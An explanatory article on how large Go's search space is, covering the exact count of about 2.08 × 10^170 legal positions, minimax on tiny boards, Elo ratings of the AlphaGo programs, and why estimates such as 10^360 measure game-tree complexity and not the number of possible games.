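# The size of Go's search space, how to read such numbers, and what AlphaGo showed

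## Go as a sequence of decisions

Go is a board game for two players, Black and White, who take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. It originated in China more than 3,000 years ago, and its rules fit on a page. The best computer programs played at amateur level until October 2015, when AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, beat a professional player on the full board.

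People usually explain why this took so long with two very large numbers. The first is the number of possible board configurations, which Google DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo* puts at 10^170. The second is the number of possible games, often given as 10^360. That estimate is roughly 250 to the power of 150, because *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives Go about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game.

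One number counts configurations, which are arrangements of the board at a single moment, and the other counts games, which are whole sequences of moves. Neither number measures how hard Go is to play well.

### The rules behind the counts

Go has several rule sets, which differ mainly in how players finish and score a game. Tromp and Taylor (1995), in *The game of Go*, use only ten short rules, and computer scientists like their rule set for that reason.

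Each point on the grid is empty, black or white. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a string, and an empty point next to a string is one of its liberties. On each turn a player either passes or places a stone on an empty point. After a placement, opposing strings without liberties come off the board, which is a capture. Then the player's own strings without liberties come off too, which is suicide. Tromp and Taylor allow suicide, but the Chinese rules do not. The order matters because a stone that has no liberties when placed survives if it captures something.

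A position is legal if every string on the board has at least one liberty, which is the case at the end of every turn. In *Combinatorics of Go*, Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) calculated the exact number of legal positions, which is about 2.08 × 10^170.

Two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, a player gets one point for each of her stones on the board and one for each empty point that borders only her colour. White usually also gets a fixed bonus, the komi, because Black has the advantage of moving first. The komi is often 7.5 points on the full board, and the half point rules out ties.

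Go needs one more rule because captures can undo each other. The basic ko rule bars a player from recreating the board from just before the opponent's last move. Positional superko, the version in Tromp and Taylor's rules, bars recreating any earlier board. The University of Alberta notes *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained* give an example on a board of two by two points, with columns a and b and rows 1 and 2. Black plays a2, White b2, Black a1. White plays b1 and captures both black stones. Black returns to a2, and White captures that stone by playing a1. White now has three stones with a single liberty, at a2. A black stone there would capture all three and be the only stone left, repeating the board after the first move. Basic ko allows this move but superko forbids it, so Black has to pass. White also passes and wins by four points.

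Superko also makes the number of possible games finite. Every stone placed must produce a board position that has not occurred before, and there are finitely many positions, so every game ends. Without such a rule, two players could capture back and forth forever.

### States, policies and values

In a sequential decision problem, someone makes a series of choices, each choice changes the situation in which the next one arises, and the payoff depends on the whole series. Go is an example. In the AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues describe it in terms of states, moves and rewards. A state s is the situation in the game, including whose turn it is. Each state has a set of legal moves, and a transition function f(s, a) gives the state that results from making move a in state s. Go involves no chance, so the same move in the same state always has the same result. The reward is zero until the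 game ends, when it is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.

The late reward makes the problem difficult. Capturing twenty stones brings no reward in itself, and a win by half a point is worth as much as a win by fifty. A player who loses after 150 moves receives a single −1 and no indication of which move caused the loss.

A policy is a rule that gives each legal move in a state a probability of being played. The rule doesn't have to be good; picking any legal move at random is a policy. A value function gives the expected result of the game from a state, assuming both players follow a stated policy from there on, so a state has a value only relative to that policy.

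For one assumption the value is special, namely that both players play perfectly. Call this optimal value V(s), seen from the side of the player to move. If the game is over, V(s) is the result. Otherwise

V(s) = the largest value of −V(f(s, a)) over all legal moves a.

The minus sign is there because the turn passes to the opponent, whose gain is the first player's loss. Applying the formula means working backwards from the ends of games to the present position. This is called minimax, and it is a case of a general method called backward induction.

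### Minimax on two points

The smallest board on which a stone can legally be played is a row of two points. Black can open by playing or passing, and White then has the same choice. Left and right are mirror images, so for now we consider only one of them. The numbers are Black's winning margin in points, without komi.

```
Black plays
├── White captures    −2
└── White passes      +2

Black passes
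├── White plays       +2
└── White passes       0
```

If White captures, White has one stone with an empty point beside it. Black cannot recapture, since that would recreate the board after the first move. White cannot fill the last point either, since the suicide would recreate the empty board. Both have to pass, and White wins by two. If White passes instead of capturing, Black keeps both points. In the third line, White has placed a stone, and Black wins by two by capturing it or loses by two by passing, so the line is worth +2. In the fourth line, neither player owns any points.

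We can now work backwards. White prefers low numbers, so Black's opening stone is worth −2 and Black's opening pass is worth 0. Black prefers high numbers, so Black passes. White passes too, and perfect play on a board with two points ends in a tie.

A weaker policy for White changes the values, even on the same board. If White tosses a coin to decide between playing and passing, while Black still plays well, the opening stone is worth the average of −2 and +2, which is 0, and the opening pass is worth the average of +2 and 0, which is +1.

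Minimax gives the right answer in any game of this kind if it covers every move. Plaat (2020) explains in *Learning to Play* that it must be this thorough because a move that looks harmless can lead to a deep attack. Minimax therefore has to search the whole tree, which grows quickly.

### The same game as a graph

The two-point board has nine possible games if left and right are counted separately. Here is the game tree, with a dot for an empty point.

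```
··
├── B· ── ·W
├── ·W ── B·
├── ·B ── W·
└── W· ── ·B
```

Each of the nine boards in the drawing stands for the complete game in which both players only pass from that position on. (In the sequences that start with a white stone, Black passed first.) Only five of the nine boards are different. The board with a white stone on the right appears twice, once because White opened there and once because White captured there. The graph below shows each position once, with a double line between two boards that a capture can turn into each other.

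```
         ··
┌─────┬──┴──┬─────┐
B· ══ ·W    ·B ══ W·
```

A game is then a walk through the graph that starts at the empty board and never visits a board twice. Tromp and Farnebäck prove that this holds for every size of board, with passes filled in wherever the same colour moves twice running. The number of such walks soon leaves the number of positions far behind:

| Board | Legal positions | Possible games |
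|---|---|---|
| 1 × 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 1 × 3 | 15 | 907 |
| 2 × 2 | 57 | 386,356,909,593 |

Part of the reason is that the same stones can be played in many different orders. Suppose ten black and ten white stones stand on a large board, far enough apart that none is ever captured. Each player could have placed their ten stones in 10! orders, so there are about 1.3 × 10^13 ways to reach the same position. The other part is that captures clear space on the board, which lets the game go on longer.

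This suggests we could save a lot of work by calculating each position's value once, storing it, and looking it up whenever another line of play reaches that position. But in Go, the value can depend on earlier moves as well as on the stones and whose turn it is. For example, the two-point board can have one white stone on the right with Black to move. If White has just captured there, Black may not recapture and loses by two. If White played there after a black pass, Black captures and wins by two.

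The full state in Go is the stones on the board, the player to move and the boards that have already occurred. The neural network in AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, therefore receives the current board, the seven boards before it and the colour to play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues say in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that they included the earlier boards because of the ban on repetition. The figure of 10^170 is a count of arrangements of stones only, so the number of full states is larger.

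### Reading powers of ten

10^170 is a 1 followed by 170 zeros. Adding 1 to the exponent multiplies the number by ten, so 10^360 is 10^190 times as large as 10^170, not about twice as large.

Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, makes the usual comparison between the number of Go positions and the number of atoms in the observable universe. With a common estimate of 10^80 atoms, there are 10^90 Go positions for every atom. Computing time is a more relevant comparison. A machine that had examined a billion positions a second since the Big Bang would have examined about 4 × 10^26 by now. A machine a million times faster would have examined about 4 × 10^32.

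Both of Go's numbers are therefore too large for any computer to play the game by examining every possibility. They don't show whether a strong player needs to do so. Go on a two-by-two board, for example, has 386 billion possible games, but nobody would call it deep.

### The programs and their ratings

DeepMind built four programs in this line. AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from games against itself. It beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and the Korean master Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero, announced on October 18, 2017, learned from self-play alone (Silver and Hassabis 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). AlphaZero followed that December and applied one learning method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go (Silver, Hubert and colleagues 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). MuZero, which followed in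 November 2019, planned with a model of the game that it had learned, while the earlier programs planned with the actual rules (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*).

Their developers compare such programs on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Only the gap between two ratings has a meaning. If one player is D points ahead of another, the expected chance of winning is

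1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 200 points gives about 75%. A lead of 230 gives 79%, which Silver and colleagues equate roughly with one amateur rank on KGS, a Go server. A lead of 400 means odds of ten to one, and 800 means a hundred to one, so Elo is a scale of exponents as well. (The AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero papers print the formula with e in place of 10. That would make a 200-point lead worth only 62%, and the percentages in the same papers fit 10.)

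The zero of the scale is arbitrary, so someone has to tie it to a known player. For AlphaGo this was Fan Hui, with a rating of 2,908. The choice of opponents also affects the ratings. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when they rated AlphaGo Zero and its predecessors, because ratings from games among the AlphaGo versions alone came out unrealistically high. The scale also rests on the assumption that strength is a single number. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no three ratings can represent those results. A program with a very high rating may therefore still lose regularly to one kind of opponent.

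## How the legal positions of Go were counted

The board has 361 points, and each is empty, black or white. That makes 3^361 ways to colour the board, or about 1.74 × 10^172. Most of these colourings cannot occur in a game, because they contain at least one string with no liberty.

Every colouring in which all strings have a liberty can occur. Two players can build it from the empty board by adding its stones one at a time, passing whenever the same colour has to move twice in a row. They never capture anything along the way, because an unfinished string has a liberty where one of its missing stones will go, and a finished string has the liberty it has in the final position. Checking each string for an adjacent empty point is therefore enough to decide whether a position is legal, regardless of how it arose.

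### All 81 colourings of a two-by-two board

A two-by-two board has 3^4 = 81 colourings. With one or two stones, every stone has an empty neighbour, so all those positions are legal. With four stones, no point is empty, so all 16 positions are illegal.

When a 2×2 board holds three stones, two of them touch the empty point. The third is diagonally opposite it, and its only neighbours are the other two stones. If at least one of them shares its colour, they form a string and the third stone has a liberty. If both are the other colour, it has no liberty and the position is illegal. The empty point can be in four places and the trapped stone can be either colour, so eight three-stone positions are illegal.

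| Stones | Colourings | Illegal | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 3 | 32 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 81 | 24 | 57 |

For larger boards, listing positions this way soon takes too long. A five-by-five board has about 847 billion colourings. In August 1994 three programmers posted programs that tested positions one by one. The largest count published at the time was 1,840,058,693 legal positions, for a four-by-five board. Tromp and Farnebäck estimate that a week of computing would have been enough to count the five-by-five board, but that a six-by-six board takes over 10,000 times longer.

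A good estimate was much easier to get than the exact count. In 1992 Achim Flammenkamp used random sampling to estimate that about 1.2% of all colourings of the full board are legal. This gave him 2.089 × 10^170 legal positions, within half a percent of the exact number.

### Counting along a line

The exact count uses dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by combining the answers to smaller ones and stores only what later steps need. Les Fables explained in an online discussion in January 2000 how to apply it to Go positions. Tromp and Farnebäck later developed his method into a full algorithm.

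A board with a single row shows how the counting works. We fill in the row from left to right. Whether the next point can be black or white depends only on the condition of the point before it, which may be empty, hold a stone whose string has a liberty, or hold a stone whose string still needs one. We keep a running total for each condition: e for empty, h for "has a liberty" and n for "needs a liberty".

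After an empty point, the next point can be empty or hold a stone of either colour, and that stone has a liberty. After a stone with a liberty, the next point can be empty, hold a stone of the same colour, which shares the liberty, or hold a stone of the other colour, which needs one. After a stone that needs a liberty, an empty point provides it and a stone of the same colour needs one too. A stone of the other colour would trap the string, so we drop that case. The new totals are

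```
new e = e + h + n
new h = 2e + h
new n = h + n
```

A string that still needs a liberty at the end of the row cannot get one, so the number of legal positions is e + h.

| Points in the row | e | h | n | Legal positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 15 |
| 4 | 19 | 22 | 12 | 41 |
| 5 | 53 | 60 | 34 | 113 |

A row of ten points has 59,049 colourings. We can count the 18,413 legal ones with nine rounds of additions, without examining any individual colouring.

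### Counting with a wider border

On a board with several rows, we can fill in one column after another, each from top to bottom. Here are three ways of filling the first two columns of a three-by-three board, with question marks for the points not yet filled.

```
B B ?     · B ?     W B ?
· W ?     · W ?     W W ?
W W ?     · W ?     · W ?
```

The second column looks the same in all three drawings. In the left and middle drawings, every stone in that column already has a liberty, and the same 21 of the 27 ways to fill the last column lead to a legal position. We can therefore add these two cases together and ignore the difference between their first columns. In the drawing on the right, the black stone still needs a liberty, and only 12 of the 27 ways are legal, so that case needs a separate total.

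Tromp and Farnebäck call the information that matters the border state. It consists of the colour of the most recently filled point in each row, which of the stones on these points still lack a liberty, and which of those stones belong to the same string. The connections are included because a single liberty is enough for a whole string.

For each new point, the program does the following:

1. It takes a border state together with its total, which is the number of partly filled boards that lead to that state.
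2. It tries empty, black and white at the new point. An empty point gives a liberty to the stones above and to the left of it, and to their strings. A new stone joins neighbours of its own colour, and the string has a liberty if any part of it does.
3. It rejects a colour that would trap a string for good. This happens when the stone to the left has the opposite colour, lacks a liberty and has no connection to another stone on the border.
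4. It adds the total to the total of each border state that results.

After processing the last point, the program adds up the totals of all border states in which every stone has a liberty. The sum is the number of legal positions.

### Why the side of the board sets the cost

The border of the full board has only 19 of the board's 361 points. If we treat two border states as one when they differ only by swapping black and white, there are between 249 billion and 363 billion of them, depending on how much of the current column is full. That is a lot of totals to store, but far fewer than 10^172.

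According to Shotwell (2016), in *John Tromp and the Big Numbers of Go*, each extra line on the board multiplies the effort of counting by about five. Testing every colouring scales far worse, because going from 18 by 18 to 19 by 19 adds 37 points, which multiplies the number of colourings by 3^37, or about 4.5 × 10^17.

Tromp and Farnebäck show that for a board with m rows and n columns, the program's running time grows no faster than m³n²λ^m, where λ is a constant below 5.4. The exponent is m because the border is m points long. The board's area determines only the number of rounds of additions and the size of the totals.

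The method also needs a board that a short border can cut in two. Go can be played on any network of points, and many networks have no such border. Farr and Morgan (2024) report in *Graph polynomials* that counting the legal positions on an arbitrary network is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. A fast method for every network is therefore very unlikely.

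### Splitting the job by remainders

The final count is 566 bits long, but an ordinary processor works with 64 bits at a time. Storing hundreds of billions of totals at full length would also have taken too much disk space. Michal Koucký, who worked with Tromp on the software, suggested keeping only remainders.

The two-by-two board, for example, has at most 81 legal positions. Suppose one computer finds that the count leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 9, and another finds a remainder of 7 when divided by 10. The only number below 90 with both remainders is 57, so that is the count. This is a case of the Chinese remainder theorem, which works whenever the divisors have no common factor. For the full board, nine divisors just below 2^64 were enough, so the work consisted of nine separate jobs.

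The remainders also help to catch errors. If one of them is even slightly wrong, the reconstructed number is wildly wrong, and a comparison with a known approximation reveals it. For large boards Tromp and Farnebäck use

L(m, n) ≈ 0.8506 × 0.96554^(m+n) × 2.97573^(mn).

The formula rests on an unproved conjecture, but with more decimal places in its constants it agrees with the exact count for the 13 by 13 board to about twelve digits.

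### The result

Tromp finished the count for the 13-by-13 board in June 2005 and for the 17-by-17 board in August 2006. He then spent years looking for someone with bigger computers. The 19-by-19 calculation ran from March 9 to December 26, 2015, on two computing clusters in Princeton and a commercial cloud server. *The Number of Legal Go Positions* (Tromp, 2016) reports that it took more than 250,000 CPU-hours, or about 28 years on a single processor, and 30 petabytes of disk traffic. On January 20, 2016, Tromp combined the nine remainders into the final count, a 171-digit number that begins 208168199381979984699.

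| Board | Colourings | Legal positions | Share legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 8.5 × 10^11 | 414,295,148,741 | 49% |
| 9 × 9 | 4.4 × 10^38 | 1.04 × 10^38 | 23% |
| 13 × 13 | 4.3 × 10^80 | 3.7 × 10^79 | 8.7% |
| 19 × 19 | 1.74 × 10^172 | 2.08 × 10^170 | 1.2% |

A smaller share of positions is legal on a larger board because there are more places where a string could lack a liberty, and one such string makes the whole position illegal.

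Nine jobs each went through roughly 300 billion border states for each of 361 points, for a total of about 10^15 updates. That was enough to count about 10^170 positions exactly, so the size of a set does not by itself determine how much work it takes to answer a question about it.

The legal positions can be counted because a border of 19 points contains everything about the left side of the board that matters for legality on the right. Nobody has found a similarly short summary that determines who wins, so being able to count the positions doesn't mean that Go is easy to solve. But the count isn't evidence that Go is hard to solve either. When Robert Jasiek asked on a computer Go mailing list whether it gave a useful clue to how hard Go is to solve, Tromp (2016), in *Number of Go positions computed at last*, answered "No clue, literally". Google DeepMind, however, introduced AlphaGo in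 2016 by giving the number of positions and saying that "this complexity is what makes Go hard for computers to play".

### What the count includes and leaves out

The count treats a position and its mirror image as different. The board has eight rotations and reflections, and swapping the colours doubles this to 16. On the two-by-two board, the 57 positions fall into 13 groups under rotation and reflection, and into 8 if we also swap colours. On the full board, nearly every position belongs to a group of 16, so Tromp gets the number of groups to about 85 correct digits by simply dividing by 16. That leaves 1.3 × 10^169. Symmetry therefore makes almost no difference to a number of this size. (A program can't always use the colour swap anyway, since only White receives komi.)

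The count leaves out the history of the game. Under the basic ko rule, including it would add little, because earlier moves bar a player from at most one point. Including that point, the player to move and whether the last move was a pass gives at most about 1.5 × 10^173 states. But under superko, a single position can have an enormous number of possible histories.

Bläser and Czerner (2026), in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History*, study how this affects the game's difficulty on boards of any size. Because a full list of earlier boards can be exponentially long, they describe the history with a logical circuit that determines whether a given board has already occurred. They prove that deciding whether Black can force a win from a position with such a history is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount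 of memory. With the basic ko rule, the corresponding problem is complete for exponential time, which computer scientists believe to be an easier class. It is still unknown whether Go with superko is EXPSPACE-complete if the input is only a position. These results describe how the difficulty grows with board size, so they do not give a figure for the 19-by-19 board.

The count also includes many positions that no sensible game would reach. One of them has 360 black stones and a single empty point, which can arise if White passes 359 times while Black fills the other points. Most of the others look like stones scattered at random, with about a third of the points empty. We can't exclude these positions because there is no precise definition of a sensible game.

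### Why the chess count is an estimate

In chess, a position is legal if some sequence of legal moves leads to it from the opening position. Chess has no simple test for this like Go's test for liberties. Showing that a position is legal requires finding a game that reaches it, and showing that it is illegal requires proving that no such game exists. These proofs are easy to get wrong. In *On the number of chess positions*, Tromp found three more mistakes in the final review of an early sample with 381 positions judged illegal.

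Estimates of the number of legal chess positions used to vary widely. *Sequencing Chess* (2016) gives 10^(42±7), a range of 14 orders of magnitude. In 2021, Tromp and Peter Österlund, the author of the chess program Texel, narrowed the range by sampling.

They first needed a suitable set to sample from. If each of a chessboard's 64 squares can be empty or hold any of the 12 kinds of piece, there are 13^64, or about 2 × 10^71, arrangements. Only about two in 10^27 of them would be legal, so a random sample of any practical size would contain none. Tromp instead used restrictions on the pieces, such as the number of pawns and possible promotions, to construct a set of about 8.7 × 10^45 positions that includes every legal one. He also found a way to number the positions, so that he could sample one by choosing a random number.

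*The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Tromp, 2025) bases its estimate on a sample of two million positions. For each one, Österlund's software found either a game that reaches it or a proof that no game can, and 112,754 were legal. Some positions have more than one number in Tromp's scheme, and correcting for this gives a legal share of 5.53%. The resulting estimate is (4.82 ± 0.03) × 10^44 legal positions, with 95% confidence. The figure of 10^47 that Plaat and many others use is about 200 times too high.

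Sensible positions are rare in this count too. The mathematician Daniel Gourion proved that fewer than 4 × 10^37 arrangements of chess pieces can arise without a pawn being promoted. Even allowing for whose turn it is and for castling rights, nearly all legal chess positions require at least one promotion, and most actual games never reach positions like these.

Google DeepMind describes Go as "a googol times more complex than chess", a googol being 10^100. The ratio of the position counts is larger, about 4 × 10^125. Neither count measures how hard its game is, so the ratio doesn't measure how much harder Go is than chess.

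### The comparison with atoms

Go has more positions than the observable universe has atoms. Physicists estimate the number of atoms by multiplying the density of ordinary matter by the volume of the observable universe and dividing by the mass of a particle. *Estimation of the information contained in the visible matter of the universe* (2021) gets 1.93 × 10^80 particles this way. Most atoms are hydrogen, whose nucleus is a single proton, so the number of atoms is also about 10^80. Including light wouldn't change the comparison much. *Are Most Particles Gravitons?* (2016) puts the number of photons at 10^89, which leaves 10^81 Go positions for each photon.

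There are too many Go positions to store in a table, even at one atom per entry. Other questions about the positions may still be answerable. For example, even the 14-by-14 board has about 10^12 positions for every atom, but Tromp and Koucký counted them exactly in August 2005.

A number below 10^80 can still be unmanageable. Chess has far fewer positions than there are atoms in the observable universe, but a machine checking 10^15 positions a second since the Big Bang would have examined only about one in 10^12 of them.

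A better upper limit on how many positions could be examined is the number of elementary operations that all the matter in the universe could have performed so far. *Computational capacity of the universe* puts this at about 10^120. A computer that had performed that many operations could have listed at most about one in every 10^50 legal positions of Go.

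## How many games of Go there are, and what 10^360 measures

The position count took months of computing, but 10^360 comes from a single multiplication. Suppose every position offers b legal moves and every game lasts d moves. There are then b ways to play the first move, b² ways to play the first two and b^d ways to play a whole game. With the AlphaGo paper's values for Go, b = 250 and d = 150, this gives

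250^150 = 10^(150 × log 250) = 10^(150 × 2.398) ≈ 10^360.

For chess the usual values are b = 35 and d = 80, and 35^80 is about 10^123. Silver and colleagues took both pairs of values from the doctoral thesis of Victor Allis, a Dutch computer scientist. The same kind of estimate for chess is much older than the thesis.

### Shannon's number

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon considered a machine that follows every line of play to the end of the game and then works backwards. He used data from the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had averaged the number of legal moves over many master games and found that it stays near 30 until a game is almost over. A move by White and a reply by Black therefore give 30 × 30 = 900 possibilities, which Shannon rounded to 10^3. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs of moves before someone resigns,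 so there are about (10^3)^40 = 10^120 lines of play.

Rounding 900 up to 1,000 makes the result 68 times larger, because the formula applies the rounding 40 times. Shannon still considered his figure conservative, because the machine would have to continue to checkmate where human players resign. Neither point affects his argument that nobody can build a perfect chess player by calculating every line. He wrote that a machine calculating one line per microsecond would need over 10^90 years for its first move, though the division actually gives about 3 × 10^106 years.

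Other writers have since presented Shannon's figure as a count of games. The Spectator's *It's a knockout*, for example, reports his estimate as at least 10^120 possible games of chess. "At least" is correct, but the true number is far larger because Shannon counted lines of typical length. A chess game can legally last for thousands of moves, since the fifty-move rule only applies after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

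### What Allis defined

Allis wanted to know which games computers could solve. For this he needed a measure of how much searching it takes to find the result under perfect play. Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, builds the measure from three definitions:

1. The solution depth of a position is the smallest depth at which a full-width search can determine the result under perfect play. A full-width search tries every legal move at every turn. Depth is in plies, and a ply is one move by one player.
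2. The solution search tree is the full-width tree of that depth.
3. The game-tree complexity of a game is the number of leaves in the solution search tree of its opening position. A leaf is a position at which the search stops.

His example is a chess position in which White has 30 legal moves. Black has 20 replies to each, at least one of which is checkmate. A search of two plies is enough to show that White loses, and its tree has 30 × 20 = 600 leaves. If a game started from this position, its game-tree complexity would be 600.

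The number of possible games from the same position is much larger, because Black can overlook the mate and play on. The difference is even clearer if one of White's 30 legal moves is checkmate. The solution depth is then one ply and the tree has 30 leaves, but White misses the mate in an enormous number of possible games.

The game-tree complexity cannot exceed the number of games, because at least one complete game passes through each leaf. It can be far smaller, because the search stops once it has settled the result.

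Nobody knows the solution depth of Go or chess, so Allis used the average length of tournament games in its place. He combined this with the average number of legal moves and called the result a "crude approximation". The figure 10^360 is therefore a rough estimate of Go's game-tree complexity, which is sometimes mistaken for the number of possible games.

In tic-tac-toe, we can compare the estimate of game-tree complexity with exact counts. Allis gives 5,478 legal positions. For the game tree, he assumes that every game fills all nine squares, which gives 9! = 362,880 leaves. Many games end sooner with three in a row, so this estimate is larger than the exact number of games, which is 255,168.

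The average tournament game may be a poor guide to Go's solution depth, because players resign when they expect to lose, usually long before a full-width search could confirm the loss. Tromp made a different guess in a mailing-list discussion that began with Jasiek (2016), *AlphaGo and the Standard Mistake in Research and Journalism*. He considered the full-width tree needed to find the perfect komi, the one that makes perfect play end in a tie. He thought it reasonable to assume that games of more than 361 moves don't affect the answer, and he put the average number of choices per move at no more than 200. That gives 200^361, or about 10^831. Tromp said he would bet at even odds on the 361-move limit, which Jasiek thought premature. Allis and Tromp were estimating essentially the same quantity, but their exponents differ by 471.

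### How the exponent moves

If b is the number of choices per move and d is the number of moves in a game, then b^d written as a power of 10 has an exponent of d × log₁₀ b. With b = 250 and d = 150, each extra move adds 2.4 to the exponent. Raising b by 10% adds about 6, and raising d by 10% adds 36. The estimate therefore depends much more on the length of the game than on the number of choices.

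The table shows the results for other values. *A Googolplex of Go Games* (Walraet, 2016) gives the values in the sixth row as a common estimate for "normal" games. Jasiek proposed those in the last row because he had heard of real games with about 450 moves.

| Legal moves (b) | Length (d) | b^d | Origin of the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 150 | 10^360 | Allis |
| 200 | 150 | 10^345 | fewer choices |
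| 300 | 150 | 10^372 | more choices |
| 250 | 200 | 10^480 | longer games |
| 250 | 211 | 10^506 | average length of professional games |
| 100 | 400 | 10^800 | Walraet |
| 200 | 361 | 10^831 | Tromp |
| 250 | 450 | 10^1079 | Jasiek |

The average of 211 moves comes from about 50,000 professional games. It combines games that ended in resignation, which lasted 186 moves on average, with games that the players finished, which averaged 257. With b = 250, the first length gives 10^446 and the second 10^616.

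Even Allis's own two values don't fit together very well. Each stone takes up a point, so the number of choices falls as the game goes on. If we ignore captures and passes and treat every empty point as a legal move, the number of ways to play 150 moves is

361 × 360 × … × 212 ≈ 10^368.

The average number of choices in this product is 286.5, and it would fall to 250 only in a game of about 223 moves. Allis used a falling product for some other games, such as qubic (four in a row on a 4 × 4 × 4 grid), but a constant for Go. That constant, 250, is too low for the first moves of a real game. MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, gives 130,683 as the number of openings of at most two turns that end with a stone, and 47,046,243, or 360 times as many, for at most three turns.

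### Why averages mislead

Suppose a player has 10 choices on one turn and 90 on the next. There are 10 × 90 = 900 ways to play the two turns, but squaring the average of 50 gives 2,500. The right average for a product is the geometric mean, which is 30 here because 30² = 900. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean is larger than the geometric mean whenever the number of choices varies, so using it makes the result too large. This hardly matters for the falling product above, where 286.5^150 is only about six times too large.

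Variation in game length matters far more. Suppose a game has 250 legal moves on every turn, and that half of the opening moves lead to games of exactly 100 moves and the other half to games of exactly 200. The average length over the opening moves is 150, so b^d gives 10^360. But the true number of games is half of 250^100 plus half of 250^200, which is about 10^479. Nearly all of these games last 200 moves, because a longer game has more turns on which to branch.

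The average length also depends on which games we count. Professional games are a tiny, unusual sample of all legal games. The players avoid bad moves and stop when the result is clear, so the average length of their games is a poor estimate of the average length of a path through the whole tree.

### Estimating a tree from random walks

There is a way to estimate the size of an irregular tree without assuming that its branches are alike. Knuth (1975), in *Estimating the Efficiency of Backtrack Programs*, describes a method that he had worked out in 1962 to predict how long a program would run. To estimate the number of leaves, we do the following:

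1. Start at the top of the tree with the number 1.
2. Multiply the number by the count of branches at the current place.
3. Follow one of those branches at random, each with the same chance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the path ends. The number is then an estimate of how many leaves the tree has.
5. Take many such walks and average their estimates.

Here is a tree with unequal branches. Think of it as a game that can end after one, two or three moves.

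```
Start
├── A    game over
└── B
    ├── C    game over
    └── D
        └── 8 possible moves, each ending the game
```

The tree has ten leaves: A, C and the eight below D. A walk can give three different estimates.

| End of the walk | Estimate | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/2 |
| C | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1/4 |
| Below D | 2 × 2 × 8 = 32 | 1/4 |

The expected estimate is 2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 32 × 1/4 = 1 + 1 + 8 = 10, the true number of leaves, even though no single walk gives 10. This works for every finite tree. The chance of reaching a particular leaf is 1 divided by the product of the branch counts on the way there, and the estimate at that leaf is the same product. Each leaf therefore adds 1 to the expected value, which equals the number of leaves. Statisticians call such a method unbiased.

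The individual estimates, however, have a standard deviation of 12.7 in this small tree, which is more than the number being estimated. Three walks in four give an estimate of 2 or 4. Even with ten walks, there is a 6% chance that none goes below D, and the average is then 4 or less.

This tree's three branching points have four branches on average, and its ten games last 2.7 moves on average, so b^d gives 4^2.7, or about 42. If we take both averages from random walks instead, we get 2.86 branches and 1.75 moves, and b^d gives about 6. Knuth's method gets the right answer because it multiplies the numbers of branches along each path before averaging.

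Knuth tested the method on a chess puzzle about the paths that a knight can take without crossing its own track. The tree of possible paths has 3,137,317,290 places. To count all the places in a tree, not just its leaves, we add up the running products along the walk. The first ten walks gave estimates from 311 to 58,736,818,301, with an average of 6.7 billion, and a single walk supplied 88% of the total. The next ten averaged only 680 million. After a computer program had made 1,000 walks, the average was 3,123,375,511, within half a percent of the true count. Knuth suspected that this might have been unusually good luck.

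He also warned of cases that no reasonable number of walks can handle. If 999 out of 1,000 walks give an estimate of 1 and the other gives 1,000,001, the correct average is 1,001, but a short series of walks will almost always give an average of 1.

One remedy is to choose some branches more often and to divide by the probability of each choice instead of multiplying by the number of branches. The estimate remains unbiased, and if the probabilities are proportional to the sizes of the subtrees, it is exact every time. In the small tree above, this means going to B with probability 9/10 and from there to D with probability 8/9. Setting these probabilities exactly requires already knowing the answer, but a good guess about which branches are large also reduces the variation.

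### Small boards with more than 10^360 games

Tromp and Farnebäck counted every possible game on boards of up to four points. For slightly larger boards, they used Pang Chen's refinement of Knuth's method, which groups together places in the tree that are likely to have subtrees of similar size.

| Board | Legal positions | Possible games |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 57 | 386,356,909,593 |
| 1 × 5 | 113 | about 10^31 |
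| 1 × 6 | 313 | about 10^100 |
| 2 × 3 | 489 | about 10^86 |
| 2 × 4 | 4,125 | about 10^530 |
| 3 × 3 | 12,675 | about 10^1100 |

According to these estimates, Go on a board of nine points has far more possible games than the 10^360 that people quote for the full board. The exponents for the two largest boards are uncertain, but unless they are huge overestimates, those boards also have more than 10^360 possible games.

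The reason is that b^d with a typical game length leaves out nearly all of the long games. On the two-by-two board, the four points can be chosen once each in only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Tromp and Farnebäck find that a position on this board has an average of 3.4 possible moves, counting both colours. With that average, b^d would need a depth of about 22 moves to reach 386 billion games.

### Bounds for the full board

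Tromp and Farnebäck prove that the number of Go games on the full board lies between 10^(10^48) and 10^(10^171), but no one has counted or even estimated it. The lower bound has about 10^48 digits, while 10^360 has 361.

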